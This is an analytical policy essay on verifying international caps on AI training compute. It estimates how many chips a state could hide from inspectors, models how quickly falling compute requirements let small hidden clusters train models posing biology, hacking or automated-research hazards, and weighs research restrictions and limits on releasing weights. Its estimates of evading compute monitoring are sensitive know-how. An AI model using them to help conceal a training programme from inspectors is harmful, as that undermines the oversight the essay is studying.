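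Governments also dislike giving foreigners this much access. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to the number of methods and how much inspectors may see. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. In the exceptional cases, Wan and colleagues found that the politics of the negotiations explained the score better than the danger of the weapons did.

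They expect AI agreements to begin with reporting duties instead of deep access to systems and data. Such duties would suit large companies with declared data centres but would achieve very little for small undeclared sites, because someone eventually has to go inside an ordinary-looking building and inspect it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that giving inspectors more access can also expose secrets. An inspector who checks a training run may learn how a laboratory works, which sites serve the military and how quickly a country could expand its computing. Governments that fear such spying restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and critics then cite that doubt to demand more access. Improved monitoring technology can make this worse, because a rival may be able to infer more from the same data in future.

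### How much detection is enough

Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

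An agreement on AI computing would require similar choices about how small a run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. Opponents of an agreement can always describe a violation that inspectors would miss and present it as proof that verification is hopeless. But according to FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors*, no nuclear arms control regime, past or present, has been completely safe against cheating.

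Nuclear inspectors work to a more limited standard. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's task as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium as eight kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require. Treaties between rival states are instead meant to let each side judge whether the other is complying. Panda and McKeon argue that good verification keeps governments from planning around the worst case. On this view, verification works if serious cheating is slow and risky enough for others to notice and respond.

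That standard works fairly well for a race to superintelligence. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario for an American–Chinese agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Other countries would meanwhile keep advancing in monitored data centres, so a violation would have to be very large to matter.

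The group is less sure about how many chips a state could hide. A reader's comment on *Plan A*, the group's list of topics for further research, quotes its estimate that China, with a year's preparation, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

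A hidden share that is tolerable in a race can be far too large for other hazards. At 3x software progress, reaching the biology hazard takes about 620 H100-equivalents for a year at the end of 2026, or 0.003% of the same stock. A programme of that size succeeds if it finishes before inspectors find it, even if it never overtakes anyone. Daley points out that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A model can be copied for almost nothing, whereas a state that diverts plutonium can make only a limited number of bombs.

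The risk of discovery can still deter a government. If it expects a 20% chance of being caught, cheating would leave it worse off on average whenever the harm from the penalty is more than four times the benefit of success. But a group that wants mass casualties may not care about penalties. The chance that at least one programme escapes also rises with the number of programmes. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching any one programme in time, and five programmes operated independently, the chance that at least one would escape would be 67%. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching each programme, it would still be 23%. A standard of verification good enough for two rival governments could fail once dozens of groups can afford the chips.

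The harm from missing a single facility depends on what has to happen after training. A biological weapon still needs laboratory work, production and delivery, which gives inspectors more time. A model for large-scale hacking can be used the day it is finished. With the methods of early 2026, however, training such a hacking model from scratch within a year took an estimated 32,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 32 MW, well within the range that satellites can detect if nobody is hiding the site.

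## How long a size cap protects, and what could extend it

Inspectors could probably find a site with 32,000 H100-equivalents today, but better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a given model requires. A size cap stops protecting against a hazard when the compute needed to train a model that poses it falls to what an undetected cluster can supply in the time available.

### The combined calculation

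On the usual assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Suppose that a hazardous model now takes C0 FLOP to train, that software progress divides this by g each year, and that a hidden cluster of N H100-equivalents can train for T years. The number of years until the cluster is large enough is

t = ln(C0 ÷ (3.1 × 10^22 × N × T)) ÷ ln g

The table uses a one-year training run and an illustrative C0 of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which lies between the figures assumed for biology and hacking. With the methods available at the start, such a run takes 16,000 chips, 16 times as many as a 1,000-chip cluster has. Software progress of 3x a year closes that gap in about 2.5 years (ln 16 ÷ ln 3).

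| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | 3x a year | 10x a year | 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |

These are the times until the run can start, so the finished model arrives a year later. Making the cluster about 60 times smaller delays the programme by less than four years at 3x a year and less than two at 10x. A state that hid 10,000 chips, which inspectors could not rule out, would wait only five months at 3x.

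The best run can be shorter than a year, because waiting longer for better methods reduces the time the run takes. The earliest finish comes from a run of 1 ÷ ln g years, which is eleven months at 3x and five months at 10x. At 10x, the shorter run finishes only about two months sooner than a year-long run would, but it more than halves the time during which inspectors could notice the cluster at work.

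An older forecast, CNAS (2024), gives similar results. It projected that the cost of training a model of fixed capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, as hardware and algorithms improved. It estimated that export controls could make training about ten times more expensive by 2027 for developers limited to older chips, but would delay the spread of any given capability by only a few years.

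### Other starting requirements

Multiplying C0 by ten adds 2.1 years to every entry at 3x and one year at 10x. The next table applies the formula to the assumed starting figures for the three hazards. Each entry gives the years in which a one-year run could first succeed, the earlier for 10x and the later for 3x.

| Hazard | Assumed requirement | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
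| Helping novices with known biological or chemical weapons | 10^26 FLOP, mid-2025 | 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2027–2030 |
| Large-scale hacking | 10^27 FLOP, early 2026 | 2027–2029 | 2028–2031 | 2029–2033 |
| Automated AI research | 10^28 FLOP, end of 2026 | 2029–2032 | 2030–2034 | 2031–2036 |

If the biology figure is right, a cap of 1,000 chips no longer prevents anyone from training such a model from scratch. It would still protect against automated AI research for several years, though the starting figure for that hazard is the least certain of the three.

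### Cheaper hardware and distillation

Counting in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, so hardware progress changes these results only if something else limits the cluster, such as the power it can draw without attracting attention. If operations per watt rise 40% a year, the combined rate is 3 × 1.4, or 4.2x a year. A site that could hold 1,000 H100-equivalents at the start would then be large enough after 1.9 years instead of 2.5, and a site that could hold 16 at the start would be large enough after 4.8 years instead of 6.3. Learning to train with 4-bit numbers would bring a one-time gain equal to about eight months of progress at 3x a year.

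Distillation lowers C0. A fivefold saving, which seems reasonable for a student model with broad abilities, shortens the waits at the 3x rate to 1.1 years for 1,000 chips, 3.2 years for 100 and 4.8 years for 16. The 10x rate already assumes a programme that learns from stronger models, so applying the saving there too would count distillation twice.

### Know-how, data and detection

The formula assumes a team as efficient as the best developers. A team that needed ten times as much compute would wait another 2.1 years if the compute required falls 3x a year, or one year if it falls 10x. A programme that also ran experiments, dividing its compute between them and the final run as MiniMax did, would need 4.4 times as much as for the final run alone, which adds 1.4 years at 3x. A shortage of private training data could add a similar delay, though nobody has measured this.

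Inspectors might also find the site before the run finishes. The tables therefore show the earliest dates a cap could fail, and most programmes would take longer.

### Whether a cap slows software progress

The formula treats g as constant, but a cap on computing might itself reduce g. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because the most valuable methods they studied improve efficiency more in larger runs. They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. By their estimate, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over the old LSTM design grows by 63% a year as training runs get larger, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. A fast historical rate measured against an old design therefore does not guarantee further savings over today's methods.

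Forethought estimated a rate of 1.9x a year for a world in which all runs stay small. At that rate, the waits in the first table become 4.3, 7.9 and 10.8 years. The actual waits would probably be shorter, because the estimate used runs of 10^18 FLOP, far smaller than those an agreement would allow.

The best evidence that caps would not slow research much comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which traced 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. A quarter were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and so needed almost no FLOP, although some took many chips to test. The experiments for the original Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat them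 in about 42 minutes.

The Transformer also had the largest scale-dependent gain in Gundlach's study, but researchers could discover it at small scale. That may not hold for later methods. The FLOP used to develop an innovation had been growing 2.5x a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. These counts also leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and might concentrate on methods that suit small models. A cap on its own would probably slow software progress somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

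AI could also raise g by doing more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability score made AI research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates that the actual gain is 9% and rising. A constant g is therefore a fair assumption for now, but could become too optimistic within the period the tables cover.

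### Routes that start from an existing model

Sixteen H100s can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a cap at that size does not protect against anything that takes less compute. That includes DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models, brief fine-tuning of a published model, and training many specialised biology models from scratch. Someone who downloads or steals an already hazardous model needs no training compute.

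For these routes, the wait lasts until a suitable model becomes available. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. A programme with 1,000 chips would wait 2.5 years to train the illustrative model at 3x, but if that lag continued, it would wait only about half a year to download a similar one.

Anthropic makes a related argument about China. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by a lack of computing power, and that they have stayed close to the leaders through large-scale distillation and gaps in export controls. Anthropic benefits commercially from controls on chip exports and distillation, but its account fits the calculation. Limits on chips hold developers back, and access to other people's models makes up for part of the shortage.

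### Lowering the cap over time

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as the compute requirement falls. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that better algorithms can weaken the link between a fixed threshold and the risk it stands for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change the training limits or the 16-chip limit immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus. They mention that the chip limit could be lowered to eight H100-equivalents.

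Halving the cap extends its protection only by the time the compute requirement takes to halve, which is 7.6 months at 3x progress per year and 3.6 months at 10x. To keep up with 3x progress, a cap of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, less than one after three, and a fifth of an H100 after four, which is roughly the speed of one high-end gaming card. At 10x, the cap would have to fall that far in less than two years.

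A lower cap also costs more to enforce and affects more people. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that monitoring every run above 10^20 FLOP is much harder than monitoring those above 10^26, and that monitoring at any threshold gets harder as the world's computing grows. Lowering the legal limit below 100 chips may do little to reduce the size of cluster that can stay hidden. It would still let authorities punish the owner of a small cluster found by chance, and would make bulk chip purchases harder to explain. Lowering the cap works best when the cap starts high, because inspectors can still find the sites it newly covers.

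### Restricting research on algorithms

Every wait is proportional to 1 ÷ ln g, so slower software progress makes it longer. The following figures again assume 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a one-year run.

| Software progress | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 2x a year | 4.0 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.5x a year | 6.8 years | 12.5 years | 17 years |
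| 1.2x a year | 15 years | 28 years | 38 years |

Slowing progress from 3x to 1.5x a year protects against a 1,000-chip cluster for slightly longer than shrinking the cluster to 16 chips would. This is the strongest argument for restricting research. Scher and colleagues dislike such restrictions but consider them necessary, because they expect any verification system that isn't draconian to last only a few years if progress runs at 3x a year.

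A sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency could also shorten the time a size cap protects. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such method could arrive with little warning. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

Their draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the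 leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

Parts of this have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, although the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Starting in 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

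AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors at AI companies could question employees, examine hardware and use AI agents to search company records, which would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for known companies, but inspecting them would not help detect a few researchers working elsewhere on eight chips, which Barnett's figures suggest is enough for a good deal of useful work.

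Restricting AI research and its publication would harm science as a whole. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for AI companies to publish more about the science of their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, partly because it would help outside researchers working on alignment and security. The same publications would give a clandestine programme its methods. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a milder restriction, to take effect only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move people and chips to other work, such as new applications.

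Restricting publication might provide part of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if leading companies keep their methods secret, developers with small budgets could catch up much more slowly. They would still catch up eventually unless shared progress stopped entirely. Nobody knows which row of the table a real restriction would match, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that to future research. Even a partial slowdown would be valuable, because hidden clusters cannot easily make up for it.

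### Approved algorithms in monitored runs

Scher and colleagues would allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if they used methods on an approved list. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement. The developer would have to submit all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also obtain copies of the model during training. An unlisted method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

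This would prevent declared facilities from using new discoveries to exceed the capabilities the training limit was meant to allow. It would also confine legitimate developers to ageing methods, although the technical body could exempt areas such as safety testing, medicine and self-driving vehicles. Developers would have to show foreign inspectors their most valuable code, and inspectors would have to decide whether a small modification counts as a new method.

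The main objection is that the list does not apply to hidden clusters or to runs below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week. If illicit research kept progressing at 3x a year, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^24 after 4.2 years. At 10x a year, it would take two years. MIRI accepts that it is gambling that illicit research will be too slow for such runs to produce superintelligence. The list is therefore useful alongside a research ban but would be a poor replacement for it.

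### Limits on releasing weights

An agreement could forbid developers from publishing the parameters of models above a certain capability level. This would be much easier to verify, because a public release is easy to notice and a hidden cluster is not. But users and safety researchers would lose the benefits of open release.

The rule's main weakness is timing. It cannot reach models people have already downloaded, so it would need to take effect before open models become capable enough to pose the hazard in question. Judging by GLM-5.3, it may already be partly too late for hacking. A single country outside the agreement could also publish a model for everyone. Even so, a cap on training would achieve little without such a rule, since the programmes the cap is meant to stop could wait for the next open model.

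### Defences against misuse

Screening DNA orders, patching software and preparing for epidemics reduce the harm from a hazardous model regardless of how its owner obtained it. These measures help even without an agreement, and they are the only ones discussed here that work against models already in circulation. However, many organisations have to keep paying for them, including hospitals and small suppliers that gain little from doing so.

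Scher and colleagues support such work but think it insufficient. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers so strongly that no affordable defence exists. Even where defenders would eventually have the advantage, attackers could succeed for a time before the defences were ready. Superintelligence might also create threats that nobody has prepared for. Their last point is convincing, but governments already know a good deal about the threats from biology and hacking. For those two hazards, the years gained by a cap are worth most if governments use them to build defences.

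### Whether size caps are worth having

Scher and colleagues argue for imposing a strict cap early. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they will have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who could train another. Each year without an agreement, the compute needed to train such a model also falls by a factor of g, and the stock of chips that inspectors will have to trace grows.

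An early cap could forgo economic growth and medical progress that stronger models might bring, so IFP warns against slowing AI lightly. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to impose one. Their argument is strongest for superintelligence and automated research, where the estimated computing power needed is still far above what a small cluster can supply.

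Others value caps as a way to gain time, whether or not the caps last. Before a meeting between the American and Chinese leaders planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that efforts to control AI were short of time and that the two countries could help create more. A few years would be enough for some tasks. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop, which is similar to several of the waits in the first table.

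Scher and colleagues doubt that a few years would be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and want a halt that could last for decades. Ending a short cap could also be dangerous. If research kept making methods three times more efficient each year, they would be 27 times more efficient by the end of a three-year cap, and companies with large data centres could apply them all at once. Relaxing the cap gradually or restricting research while it is in force would reduce this danger.

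Sceptics doubt that any cap can work if dangerous systems need very little compute. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and the efficiency of human learning makes this hard to dismiss. A cap might even bring such systems closer, since researchers with few chips have more reason to look for methods that need less compute.

The best reply, from the same commenter, is to plan for the cases in which governments can enforce a cap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed to train a dangerous model is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from 10^20 to 10^28 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s training for a year would fall short in 54% of cases. After three years of progress at 3x a year, it would still fall short in 36%. A cap can therefore reduce the danger without working in every case.

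This reply is persuasive as long as governments do not mistake a cap for complete protection. If the sceptics are right about the compute, the cap fails, but the world would have faced the same danger without it. A more serious objection is that a cap may encourage more efficient methods, which is a strong reason to combine the cap with limits on research.
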